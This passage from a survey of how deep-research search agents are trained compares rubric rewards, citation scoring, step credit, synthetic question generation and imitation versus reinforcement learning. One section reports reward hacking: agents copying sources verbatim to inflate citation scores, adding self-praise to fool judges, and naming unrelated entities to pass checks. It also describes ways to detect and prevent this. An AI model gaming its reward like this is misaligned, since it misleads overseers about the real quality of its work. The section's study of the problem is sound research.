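| Closed-book rubrics | 55.6 | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| Search-based rubrics | 56.7 | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

Search-based rubrics gave the best average, but nearly all the improvement in every run was on ScholarQA-CS2, which also consists of scientific questions and bases half its score on citations. On the other three benchmarks, the general and closed-book rubrics made the agent worse, while the search-based rubrics left two scores about level and lowered ResearchQA by 1.7 points. In this short test, then, the search-based rubrics helped mostly by limiting losses on those three benchmarks.

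In a longer comparison, evolving criteria raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. Shao and colleagues also trained an agent on random rewards, because Qwen models sometimes improve under rewards that carry no information. That agent did worse than the agents trained with either kind of rubric.

Another test replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from. After 1,000 steps, the average score had risen from 53.9 to 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT models wrote the criteria and judged the reports. Shao and colleagues conclude that the method does not rely on a stronger judge, but the scores on individual benchmarks make that less certain. Both agents gained about 13 points on ScholarQA-CS2, but across the other three benchmarks the average gain was 2.3 points with the GPT models and 0.8 with Qwen3-8B. Part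 of this difference may arise because Qwen3-8B received only the final reports, as the full rollouts did not fit in its context window.

If one search improves a rubric, more research might improve it further. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model researches each question in depth before writing the criteria. An 8-billion-parameter agent trained on 1,000 such examples, with rubrics written by Google's Gemini, scored 40.0 on LocalSearchBench, 2.9 points above the best earlier agent in the comparison. DR Tulu used about 9,000 examples for reinforcement learning. The paper compares its own 1,000 with a total of 25,000 for DR Tulu, which includes 16,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning. The new agent also started from a fine-tuned model, but the 1,000 examples cover only its reinforcement learning.

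### General qualities and reference reports

Some developers use a simpler reward built mainly on general qualities. *O-Researcher* (2026), from the AI agent team of the phone maker OPPO, combines three parts:

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\mathrm{quality}} + 0.2\,R_{\mathrm{tool}} + 0.2\,R_{\mathrm{format}}$$

For the first part of the reward, a judge model scores the report's comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. The judge receives only the question and the report, so the reward does not check the claims against their sources. The format part checks that the markers in the agent's output are complete.

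The tool part depends on $N$, the smaller of the agent's search count and page-visit count. It is 0 if $N$ is below 2, rises linearly from 0 at two to 1 at eight, and drops to −1 above eight. An agent with five searches and four page visits has an $N$ of 4 and earns 0.33. The OPPO team meant this to discourage both too little and too much tool use. But because $N$ is the smaller count, an agent that opens eight pages earns the full reward even if it runs eighty searches.

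The reports grew steadily longer during training, which the team took as a sign that the model was learning to write in more detail. The same trend would appear if the judge gave longer reports higher scores, so length alone doesn't show whether the reports improved.

Xie and colleagues also score QUEST's report tasks on those four general qualities, as DeepResearch Bench does. Each quality is a branch of a "rubric tree", with criteria specific to the question beneath it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generates the criteria and assigns the weights three times, and the program averages the three sets. For tasks with checkable facts, the whole tree is specific to the task. Each of its lowest criteria gets a yes or no, and a Python script written by GPT-5 combines the answers.

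Two earlier ways of scoring QUEST's reports had failed. In the first, the judge marked each report on its own, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion. About half the reports scored close to 1, so the score could not separate good reports from bad ones. In the second, Xie and colleagues had the judge compare each report with one from a stronger model and declare a win, tie or loss. The agent lost nearly every time, so almost every score was zero.

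DR Tulu uses the same three marks that failed for QUEST. They are workable in DR Tulu possibly because it discards any added criterion that every report satisfies.

In QUEST's final design, the judge reads the agent's report next to a reference report by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gives each a mark from 0 to 10 on every criterion. The rubric tree combines the marks into a total between 0 and 1 for each report. The pairwise score is:

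$$\mathrm{Score} = \frac{J(\mathrm{agent})}{J(\mathrm{agent}) + J(\mathrm{reference})}$$

If the agent's report has a total of 0.72 and the reference report 0.80, the score is 0.72/1.52, or 0.474. The training program then converts the score into one of five reward levels:

| Pairwise score | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to just under 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to just under 0.475 | 0.5 |
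| 0.425 to just under 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | 0 |

The report in the example earns 0.5, but a total of 0.73 would have earned 0.75. The levels keep most small fluctuations in the marks from affecting training, but a small difference near a boundary can change the reward a lot. A report earns nothing if its total is less than about 74% of the reference report's.

Small differences in rubric scores may not reflect real differences in quality. Xie and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. They used rubric scores to choose the better report in each pair, but saw no improvement. They suspect that reports differ in too many ways for such a ranking to be reliable.

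Rubric trees are also slow to evaluate, taking about 4 minutes per rollout on average and up to 30 minutes. QUEST's training program therefore updates the model as soon as enough rollouts have been scored, without waiting for a whole batch.

### Rewarding citations

A well-written report can still cite sources that don't support its claims, so several projects score the citations separately. For DR Tulu, a language model splits the report into claims. For each cited claim, a judge then decides whether the cited text supports it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0), and whether the text is relevant (1 or 0). An uncited claim gets 1 for relevance, and its support mark is 1 if it doesn't need a citation and 0 if it does. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two marks, which is zero if either mark is zero.

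Suppose the lighthouse report makes four claims. One has full support from its source and scores 1. One has partial support and scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. One needs a citation but has none, so it scores 0. The last is common knowledge and scores 1. The average is 0.67. The complete citation reward is 0.6 times this average plus 0.4 times the share of citations that point to something the agent retrieved. If all of them do, the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 = 0.8.

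Two smaller rewards encourage the right format and at least three searches. The format reward reached its maximum early in training and had little effect after that.

The evidence on DR Tulu's citation reward is mixed. Shao and colleagues trained the agent with and without it from step 650 to step 1,300, and the version without it scored slightly higher on average (61.2 against 60.6). In the main run, they switched the reward off at step 650 because it slowed training and no longer seemed to help. They restored it from step 3,350 to the end because the agent's citations had got worse, so the agent could apparently do without it only for a while. Over the full reinforcement learning stage, citation precision on ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 65.3% to 90.5%, and recall from 51.6% to 71.6%.

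For QUEST, the program fetches each cited page, and GPT-5-mini labels the citation as supported, unsupported or unknown. The fact-checking score, $s_{\mathrm{fact}}$, is the share of supported citations, leaving out the unknown ones. The total reward combines it with the rubric reward:

$$R = 0.75\,s_{\mathrm{rubric}} + 0.25\,s_{\mathrm{fact}}\,s_{\mathrm{rubric}}$$

A report with a rubric reward of 0.5 and 80% of its citations supported earns 0.375 + 0.1 = 0.475. Because the formula multiplies the two scores, good citations can't make up for failing the task. A report without citations gets a fact-checking score of zero, but one that cites sources for only a few safe claims could get a perfect score. DR Tulu's version prevents this by checking whether each uncited claim needs a source.

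Citations can also improve training on short-answer tasks. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, point out that an outcome reward treats a lucky guess and a careful search as equal. Their method, C-GRPO, turns the question itself into a rubric. For the question about Edda Varnholt, a language model would list three statements: Varnholt was born in a certain village, a certain lighthouse is the nearest to that village, and that lighthouse has a certain height. A judge model then makes three checks:

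- The final response must name the people, places or things in the statement.
- The pages that the response cites must support the statement.
- The statement must connect to the final answer, either directly or through other supported statements.

The rubric reward $R_{\mathrm{rubric}}$ is the share of statements that pass all three checks, divided by the highest share in the group of rollouts. It counts only when the answer is right:

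$$R = 0.7\,R_{\mathrm{outcome}} + 0.3\,R_{\mathrm{outcome}}\,R_{\mathrm{rubric}}$$

A rollout that correctly answers 28 metres and supports all three statements scores 1. One that gives the right answer but supports only two statements scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9. A rollout with a wrong answer scores 0.

Zhang and colleagues trained 4B and 30B-A3B agents on 2,234 synthetic questions. With an outcome reward alone, the agents learned to rely on the last few clues in a question and left the others unchecked. On BrowseComp questions that all the 30B-A3B agents solved, those trained on outcomes alone supported an average of 4.0 out of 10.1 statements, compared with 4.5 before reinforcement learning and 5.2 after training with C-GRPO.

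C-GRPO also improved accuracy over the outcome reward. With the 64,000-token window used in training, the average gain across four short-answer benchmarks was 5.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter agent and 2.6 for the larger one. With a window twice as long, the gains grew to 8.0 and 6.0 points. An agent that checks its answer seems to benefit more from the extra room than one that stops at the first plausible candidate.

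The rubric reward worked better when it was restricted to rollouts with correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave it to wrong rollouts too, the smaller agent scored 13.3% on BrowseComp, compared with 17.5% under the restriction and 14.1% before reinforcement learning. In groups with few correct rollouts, some wrong ones had scored above average, so training made them more likely.

### Credit for single steps

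A rubric score for the finished report, like any outcome reward, applies equally to every search in the rollout. *Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) also uses the rubric to score individual steps. For each criterion, it records the evidence that the agent has already found.

When the agent opens a page, a judge model compares it with that record. For each criterion, the page scores 0 if it adds nothing, 0.2 for partial new support and 0.5 for valuable new evidence. For example, the first page with measured energy savings from LED lamps might score 0.5 on the energy criterion, while a second page with the same measurements would score 0.

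A search earns the credit of the pages it led to, plus 0.1 for each criterion supported by the snippet of a result the agent never opened. No step can earn more than 1.

The training program converts these credits into advantages by comparing all the research steps in the group of rollouts. It adds each step's advantage to the usual GRPO advantage for the whole rollout, while the text of the final report receives only the whole-rollout advantage. The reward used for the whole-rollout advantage weights the rubric at 0.70, citations at 0.15, and format, number of searches and length at 0.05 each.

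Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 7,149 questions from DeepRubric, a dataset whose creators wrote each question and its rubric from the same tree of evidence. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, was the judge. With the same starting model and data, the agent averaged 58.2 across four report benchmarks with ordinary GRPO and 61.7 with step credit.

Most of the benefit of step credit appears to come from the record of earlier evidence. On three of the benchmarks, removing step credit lowered scores by 3.5 points on average. Keeping the credit but ignoring the record lowered them by 3.0, perhaps because the agent could then earn credit repeatedly for the same evidence.

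This is a clearer gain than Zhao and colleagues found for process rewards on short-answer tasks. Step credit may work better for reports because a rubric has many parts and a single page can help with one of them. But the comparison uses one training run per method, and smaller changes to the credit rules also shifted the average by a point or two.

The trained agent also needed fewer steps. With a limit of eight research steps, it scored 67.7 on questions held out from DeepRubric, while the GRPO agent's best score was 66.4, with a limit of twelve. Shorter rollouts cut the training time from 75 hours to 64, even though each one required about 29 extra judgements. But the judge ran on separate machines, so total compute may not have fallen.

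### When the agent learns to please the judge

An agent can raise its reward without writing better reports, a problem known as reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as a sum of three parts:

$$J = r_{\mathrm{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the real quality of the report, $B$ is the effect of the judge's biases and $\epsilon$ is random error. The biases include preferences for long answers, flattery and self-praise in the text. Reward hacking occurs when training increases $B$.

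Researchers have seen several forms of reward hacking. Shao and colleagues found reports that copied retrieved passages word for word, which makes citation scores almost perfect because the source plainly supports the claim. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models added long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. When Zhang and colleagues removed C-GRPO's third check, the agent learned to name things that fitted single statements but were unrelated to its answer, and its BrowseComp score fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Zhang and colleagues also count at most 20 cited pages, so that an agent can't pass the checks by citing everything it has seen.

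DR Tulu's negative criteria are meant to catch such tricks as they appear. In a small demonstration, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a single request, to write a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. The only initial criterion was that the survey should mention the first paper on the subject. Some responses contained irrelevant Python code, a known habit of Qwen models, and nothing in the initial reward discouraged it. The code became less common after the rubric-writing model added a criterion against it.

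Other projects try to prevent the problem. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in the criteria before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the rubric keeps changing as the agent trains.

*Rubric Dropout* also describes a way to detect reward hacking. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family score the same responses. A constant gap between their scores may only mean that one judge is more lenient. If the gap widens during training, the agent is learning to exploit the training judge. The stronger judge can also be wrong, so the gap measures disagreement between the judges rather than the quality of the responses.

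A rising training reward is weak evidence of better reports, and comparing rewards between runs can be badly misleading. Shao and colleagues trained two agents with reinforcement learning, only one of which had first been through supervised fine-tuning. The agent without supervised fine-tuning earned a higher training reward and used many more tool calls, but did much worse on the benchmarks. Within a single run, however, higher reward usually went with better benchmark scores.

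Shao and colleagues suggest several causes, which they have not tested separately. The benchmarks use different judge models from the one used in training, and their rubrics, some of them written by experts, may cover qualities that the training criteria missed. The weaker agent may also have produced groups of eight reports that were all poor, leaving the judge to choose between them on superficial features.

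## Is copying a stronger model enough, or does practice add something?

Supervised fine-tuning takes far less compute than reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues used 136 GPU hours to fine-tune DR Tulu and 27,000, about 200 times as many, for the final reinforcement learning run. If a small agent could learn everything it needs by copying a stronger model's rollouts, most of that compute would be unnecessary. Both methods, however, need questions that an agent can't answer in one or two searches.

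### Writing questions that take dozens of searches

Such questions are slow to write by hand, so developers generate them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WebSailor-V2*, describe how they made more than 30,000 for the successor to WebSailor. Their program starts from one person, place or thing, searches the web for related ones, and records how they connect. Starting from the invented botanist Edda Varnholt, it might collect these facts:

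- Varnholt was born in Skarvik in 1871.
- The lighthouse nearest to Skarvik has a tower 28 metres tall.
- Tomas Reike designed that lighthouse, which opened in 1904.
- Reike's brother Anton was a ship's surgeon.
- Varnholt named a lichen after Anton Reike.

The facts form a loop, from the botanist to the village, the lighthouse, the engineer, the surgeon and back to the botanist. The program picks the height of the tower as the answer. Asking for the lighthouse nearest to Edda Varnholt's birthplace would be too easy, because the name gives the agent an obvious first search. A language model therefore replaces the names and dates with vaguer descriptions:

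> A botanist born in the second half of the nineteenth century named a lichen after a ship's surgeon. The surgeon's brother designed a lighthouse near the village where the botanist was born, and it opened in the first decade of the twentieth century. How tall is its tower?

A single search won't answer this question. Several botanists may have named lichens after ship's surgeons, so the agent has to test each one against the other clues. It can do this because the clues form a loop, in which the right botanist's birthplace and the surgeon's brother must both lead to the same lighthouse.

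According to Li, Zhang and colleagues, earlier methods such as WebExplorer's grow outwards from a simple starting question, so they mostly produce branching structures without loops. Their graphs average about 30 entities, each linked to two or three others. The program uses random walks to pick out smaller pieces of different shapes and writes questions about each. Some questions also contain a false detail, such as the opening year of a different lighthouse by the same engineer, which the agent has to notice and reject.

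Generated questions may be better for training than human-written ones. When Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the BrowseComp test questions, it did substantially worse than one trained on their own synthetic data. They suspect that the BrowseComp questions are too few and too inconsistent for a model to learn a general pattern.

Xie and colleagues built QUEST's fact-finding tasks from requirements that an answer must meet. Starting from trending search terms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 browsed the web, arranged the requirements it found into a rubric tree, and turned the tree into a question. Only 5,934 of 17,000 such tasks passed the automatic checks. Ten people then inspected 100 of the tasks used for fine-tuning, sometimes spending more than an hour on one, and judged 99 of the questions clear, solvable and faithful to their rubric trees.

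### Collecting a teacher's rollouts

To produce examples, a teacher model attempts the questions with search tools, and a program keeps the rollouts that meet some standard. The table compares four projects.

| Agent | Teacher | Rollouts used | Main test for keeping a rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | GPT-5 | 16,000 | Correct format, and a correct answer on short-answer tasks |
| OpenResearcher | GPT-OSS-120B | About 55,000 | Correct final answer |
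| QUEST | Tongyi DeepResearch | 23,920 | Full marks on fact-finding tasks, or a good enough report |
| OpenSeeker-v2 | Not named | 10,600 | A minimum number of tool calls |

OpenAI does not disclose GPT-5's internal reasoning, so DR Tulu's training examples use thoughts that GPT-5 wrote on request. Shao and colleagues mixed real user questions that call for reports with short-answer questions. The fine-tuned agent did much worse on every report benchmark when the report questions were left out. Leaving out the short-answer questions instead made its short answers worse, though its reports were about as good.

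*OpenResearcher* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) relies on many attempts at few questions. The teacher, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, attempted about 6,000 questions sixteen times each, searching a stored collection of 15 million documents. More than 97,000 attempts remained after the researchers removed those that ran too long, contained broken tool requests or never reached an answer. About 57% of the remaining attempts had the right answer. The wrong ones averaged 71.7 tool calls, compared with 38.4 for the right ones, mostly because the teacher kept rewording its searches. The teacher failed all sixteen attempts on about a fifth of the questions.

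For QUEST, the teacher attempted each task five times. When a fact-finding attempt fell short, the program showed the teacher which criteria it had failed and let it retry up to three times. The teacher solved 5,070 of the 5,934 fact-finding tasks this way. The other 864 had no successful rollout to copy, so Xie and colleagues set them aside for reinforcement learning, where the rubric tree can still give partial credit. On report tasks, GPT-5.2 polished the teacher's final text, and the program kept reports with a total score at least about 90% of the reference report's.

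Fine-tuning then adjusts the student model to reduce this loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$$

$y_t$ is a token the teacher wrote, $h_t$ is everything before it in the rollout, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the student gives that token. The teacher's next search word adds 3.0 to the loss if the student gives it a probability of 5%, and 0.7 if the student gives it 50%.

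Training on the teacher's searches resembles GRPO with the same positive advantage for every rollout, so the loss has no term that lowers the probability of a bad search. Every history $h_t$ also comes from the teacher, so the student learns to continue the teacher's searches but gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes.

### The case for imitation alone

OpenSeeker-v2 reports the strongest results from imitation. Du and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, a version of the Alibaba model that reasons at length before it answers. They changed the first OpenSeeker's examples in three ways. Each question draws on a larger piece of the graph, so the agent has to combine more facts. The model that writes the rollouts has more tools. The program discards any rollout with too few tool calls, on the grounds that a quick lookup teaches little about long searches. The examples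 average 64.7 steps, up from 47.0 in the first version.

The table lists scores Du and colleagues collected for agents of about 30 billion parameters. The scores for other groups' agents come from those groups' reports or public leaderboards.

| Agent | Training | BrowseComp | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-V2 | Fine-tuning only | 24.4 | 61.7 |
| WebSailor-V2 | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 35.3 | 73.7 |
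| WebLeaper | Fine-tuning only | 27.7 | 66.0 |
| WebLeaper | With reinforcement learning | 38.8 | 72.0 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Continued pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 43.4 | 75.0 |
| OpenSeeker-v1 | Fine-tuning only | 29.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenSeeker-v2 | Fine-tuning only | 46.0 | 78.0 |

OpenSeeker-v2 scored higher than Tongyi DeepResearch, whose training had two more stages. Its 2.6-point lead on BrowseComp is small, since chance alone can move a score on 1,266 questions by a point or two and the test set-ups differed. On BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart, it led by 11.4 points.

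The choice of examples matters a great deal. The first version of OpenSeeker used slightly more examples (11,700) than OpenSeeker-v2 but scored 16.5 points lower on BrowseComp. Du and colleagues changed the graphs, the tools and the filter together, so we can't tell from their results which change helped most. *OpenSeeker* (2026), the report on the first version, compares agents fine-tuned on five different sets of 10,000 to 15,000 examples. They scored between 20.7% and 29.5% on BrowseComp, all far below OpenSeeker-v2.

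OpenResearcher also shows a large gain from fine-tuning. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, a 30B-A3B model, on eight GPUs for about eight hours. It reached 54.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, up from 20.8% before the training. The gains were smaller on the live web, which was not used in training. Scores there rose from 10.6% to 26.3% on BrowseComp, from 50.5% to 64.1% on GAIA, and from 55% to 65% on xbench-DeepSearch.

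These results show that fine-tuning on good examples can match another group's longer and more expensive training. Du and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether it would improve OpenSeeker-v2 further. In the table, reinforcement learning added about 11 points on BrowseComp to both WebSailor-V2 and WebLeaper. But those agents started from much lower scores, and better examples might have produced some of the same gains.

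### What the student takes from the teacher

A student that copies well should score close to its teacher. OpenResearcher's teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 62.2% on BrowseComp-Plus with the same three tools. OpenResearcher scored 54.8%, closing about four fifths of the gap between its score before training and the teacher's, with a quarter of the teacher's parameters.

The student model doesn't seem to need correct answers to learn from. Li, Jiang and colleagues trained it on three selections of rollouts and tested each version on BrowseComp-Plus. It scored 54.8% when trained on only correct rollouts, 55.1% on only incorrect ones, and 54.5% on a mixture. A failed rollout still shows how to phrase a query, when to open a page and how to look for evidence in it, and the student seems to learn mainly these habits from fine-tuning.

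Whether the evidence was there to find matters much more. Li, Jiang and colleagues had built their collection to include about 10,000 documents that support the answers. In one test, they left those documents out and collected new rollouts. The share of rollouts that found a supporting document fell from 29.5% to 1.7%, yet the teacher still answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, presumably often from memory. A student trained on these rollouts scored 6.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, well below the untrained model. The researchers collected only four rollouts per question in this test, but having fewer examples can hardly explain a score below the untrained model's.

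Many of those rollouts would have passed a check on the final answer. A rollout may reach the right answer and still include fruitless searches, which the student copies too.

The student can also learn habits that fit only one set of tools. Fine-tuning made QUEST's 35-billion-parameter model worse on only one fact-finding benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus. Agents in that test had just one search tool, but the fine-tuned model kept calling other tools that appeared in its training examples.

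QUEST allows a direct comparison of a student with its teacher, because the 30-billion-parameter QUEST and Tongyi DeepResearch both started from Qwen3-30B-A3B. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions, WideSearch tests broad information-gathering, and LiveResearchBench contains report tasks.

| Benchmark | Tongyi DeepResearch (teacher) | QUEST-30B (student) |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 43.4 | 37.0 |
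| Humanity's Last Exam | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| GAIA | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 44.5 | 48.2 |
| Mind2Web 2 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| WideSearch | 37.3 | 54.2 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| LiveResearchBench | 56.3 | 74.1 |

The student is behind on the first three benchmarks, which mostly test finding a single answer, the kind of task Tongyi DeepResearch trained on. It is ahead on the other five, including both report benchmarks. Several parts of QUEST's training could explain this. The program kept only the teacher's best attempts, GPT-5.2 improved the reports, and the student was then trained further with reinforcement learning. The student also condenses its search history when its context window fills up.

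An agent trained only by imitation can still benefit from reinforcement learning done on the model it copies. Tongyi DeepResearch acquired some of its skill through reinforcement learning, so any student trained on its rollouts benefits from that training without doing its own. The OpenSeeker-v2 report doesn't name the model that generated its rollouts, so readers can't tell how much of the agent's ability came from another model's reinforcement learning.

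### The case for practice

DR Tulu provides the clearest evidence that practice can add something the examples did not. The table compares its scores after each training stage with those of GPT-5 using the same search tools.

| Model | Average | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 31.9 | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 |
| After fine-tuning | 53.9 | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
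| After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning | 59.6 | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 |
| After the full run | 65.6 | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5, same search tools | 51.3 | 61.1 | 31.1 | 62.8 | 50.3 |

Fine-tuning contributed 22.0 points and reinforcement learning 11.7. Fine-tuning therefore gave far more improvement for the resources it used, but more of it would probably not have produced the remaining gain. Shao and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples and found that report scores rose sharply with just 5% of them and levelled off after about half. By then the student's average was already slightly above GPT-5's with the same tools, and reinforcement learning increased that lead to 14.3 points.

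This comparison makes the student look slightly better than it should. GPT-5 scores much higher with OpenAI's own search (65.8 on average, partly measured on samples of 100 questions), so DR Tulu's tools and instructions lowered its score. GPT-5 still beat the fully trained student by about 5 points on DeepResearch Bench, where better imitation might have raised the student's score.

Reinforcement learning improved some benchmark scores earlier in training than others. In the first 1,000 steps, the score on ScholarQA-CS2 rose by 13.5 points, HealthBench by 4.1 and DeepResearch Bench by 1.1. Over the rest of the run, ScholarQA-CS2 rose by only 2.5 points, while HealthBench rose by 10.6 and DeepResearch Bench by 5.3. If training had stopped at 1,000 steps, reinforcement learning would have seemed to improve mainly scientific reports with citations.

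The timing also complicates outside comparisons, because developers have used different versions of DR Tulu. The model card, rl-research's *DR Tulu-8B*, lists releases from training steps 1,000, 1,900 and 4,000, the last in February 2026. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* tested a fine-tuned and a reinforcement-trained DR Tulu on six benchmarks of agent tasks and expert reasoning. The reinforcement-trained version scored higher on three, lower on two and the same on one, and its average was 0.6 points lower. DR Tulu's large gains on reports evidently did not extend to every kind of task.

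WebSailor-V2 gives some idea of what practice changes on short-answer tasks. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the agent was right on a single attempt and how often it was right at least once in three. The table shows the gains from reinforcement learning in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gain on one attempt | Gain in three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 10.9 | 7.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 15.8 | 12.2 |
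| xbench-DeepSearch | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| GAIA | 8.1 | 2.9 |

Before reinforcement learning, the agent could already solve most questions in the two easier benchmarks within three attempts. Training mainly helped it solve them on the first attempt. On the BrowseComp sets, the trained agent also solved more questions within three attempts, and Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that it became able to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

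Three attempts per question are too few to show whether reinforcement learning gave the agent new abilities or only made it more reliable. If the fine-tuned agent solves a question 5% of the time, it has a 14% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 50%, that chance becomes 88%, even though the agent could already solve the question. Testing with dozens of attempts would distinguish the two explanations much better. The gain is valuable to someone using the agent in either case.

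### Separating QUEST's stages

QUEST adds a training stage before fine-tuning, which Xie and colleagues call mid-training. The model practises two narrow skills on about 1.36 million examples, condensing a long search history into a short record and picking out the relevant information from a raw web page. The examples are by-products of collecting the rollouts, and the targets are GPT-5-mini's summaries and extracts. This stage took about five days on 32 GPUs, while fine-tuning took one day.

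Xie and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-35B-A3B untrained, after fine-tuning alone, after mid-training and fine-tuning, and after all three stages. The stages had different effects:

- Fine-tuning alone improved most of the fact-finding scores but made reports worse than the untrained model's.
- Adding mid-training before fine-tuning improved performance overall.
- Reinforcement learning greatly improved the reports and slightly lowered scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam.

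The full sequence of stages gave the best overall results. Xie and colleagues suspect that the last stage's emphasis on readable, well-organised reports weakened the model's general reasoning, which may explain the losses in that stage.

The same three stages don't separate neatly into imitation and practice. QUEST's reinforcement learning used only 1,133 tasks, and 864 of them were fact-finding tasks that the teacher had never solved. Their difficulty may help explain why fact-finding improved less than report-writing. Practising on easier tasks might have helped the agent more.

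Training on long texts can also help an agent that has stopped improving through search practice. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) describes agents of 4 and 9 billion parameters whose performance levelled off under continued reinforcement learning on search tasks. Adding a long-text stage, followed by more search practice, gave higher scores on all three benchmarks than search practice alone. Right after the long-text stage, BrowseComp scores had stayed level or dropped slightly, while scores on the other two benchmarks had mostly improved. BrowseComp may depend more on choosing good searches early on, which reading long texts doesn't teach.

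### Can an agent learn by practice alone?

Li, Zhang and colleagues call fine-tuning "a critical prerequisite" for reinforcement learning in small models. They reason that an untrained agent almost never solves a hard question. With eight rollouts per question and a success rate of 1%, for example, GRPO would learn nothing from 92% of the questions.

DR Tulu seems to support this. Shao and colleagues trained one version by reinforcement learning directly from Qwen3-8B, and it did much better than the untrained model. A version trained on 5% of the example rollouts, about 800, before reinforcement learning did better, and one that started from all 16,000 did better still.

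A lack of successes can't be the whole explanation, though, because DR Tulu's rubrics give partial credit, so even poor reports receive different scores. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward did not always go with better benchmark scores, so an agent can raise its reward without writing better reports. The examples may have helped by giving the agent sound habits at the start, so that raising the reward also meant writing better reports.

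Ai2 describes DR Tulu 2, its 4-billion-parameter agent, as trained "without any distillation", meaning that it did not copy a stronger model. Le Fil IA's *DR Tulu 2* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the average score of the base model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 30.8 to 49.3 across ten benchmarks. The trained agent had the best score of any open deep research agent on nine of the ten. This 18.5-point gain from practice alone suggests that small models don't always need to learn from a stronger model first.

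The newer base model is a likely reason. Alibaba's announcement of Qwen3.5 included BrowseComp results, which suggests that the company had already prepared these models to use search tools. Xie and colleagues could not reproduce those results with their set-up. But Chen, Faria and colleagues report in *DR Tulu 2* that the untrained model already answered 27.5% of questions correctly on the live web, in a test across three domains. If every question were equally hard, 92% of eight-rollout groups would contain both successes and failures. The share would be lower in practice because questions vary in difficulty, but the model had successes to learn from at the start.

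Other results also suggest that the base model matters. Xie and colleagues applied QUEST's training to both Qwen3-30B-A3B and the slightly larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The newer model scored 45.5% on BrowseComp, 8.5 points more than the older one, and beat it by 12.6 points on Humanity's Last Exam. *CAFE* (2026) reports results for an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fine-tuning raised its exact-match score on BrowseComp-Plus from 4.4% to 5.3%, and GRPO raised it to 6.8%. Neither imitation nor practice made that model good at hard searches, although easier training tasks may partly explain this.

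Imitation can also do more harm to a capable base model. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on rollouts from Tongyi DeepResearch, which was built on an older Qwen model, and the fine-tuned model wrote worse reports than before. DR Tulu 2 skipped this step, which may have helped it avoid a similar decline.

Other models contributed to DR Tulu 2's training. A deep research agent wrote its training questions and the means of checking the answers. Qwen3.5-4B, the model Ai2 started from, may also have learned from larger models when Alibaba trained it. "Without any distillation" therefore describes only Ai2's part of the training.

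The two DR Tulu projects differ in their tasks and rewards as well as their base models, so comparing them can't show which difference is the cause. A cleaner test would be to train both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-4B on DR Tulu 2's tasks, each with and without a few hundred example rollouts. If the examples helped only Qwen3-8B, the cause would be what the newer model had already learned.

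## Can an agent learn to search the web without using the live web?

During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu 2 used only simulated search environments, not a real search engine. Most earlier agents learned to search using the live web or a stored copy of Wikipedia. Offline training is useful only if the skill carries over to the live web, where people will use the agent. If an agent trained offline does worse there than one trained on the live web, researchers call the difference the sim-to-real gap.

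### Fees, waits and changing pages

According to Ai2, one attempt at a research task often involves more than 100 searches, and a training run can generate roughly 10 million. Search fees for the original DR Tulu were about $5,000 per run. That was probably a small part of the total cost, since the final run's 27,000 GPU hours would cost $54,000 at an assumed $2 an hour.

Delays are harder to fix with money. Shao and colleagues built a tool library for DR Tulu that stores search results for reuse and accounts for the search services' rate limits, but those limits still determined the speed of the 70-day run.

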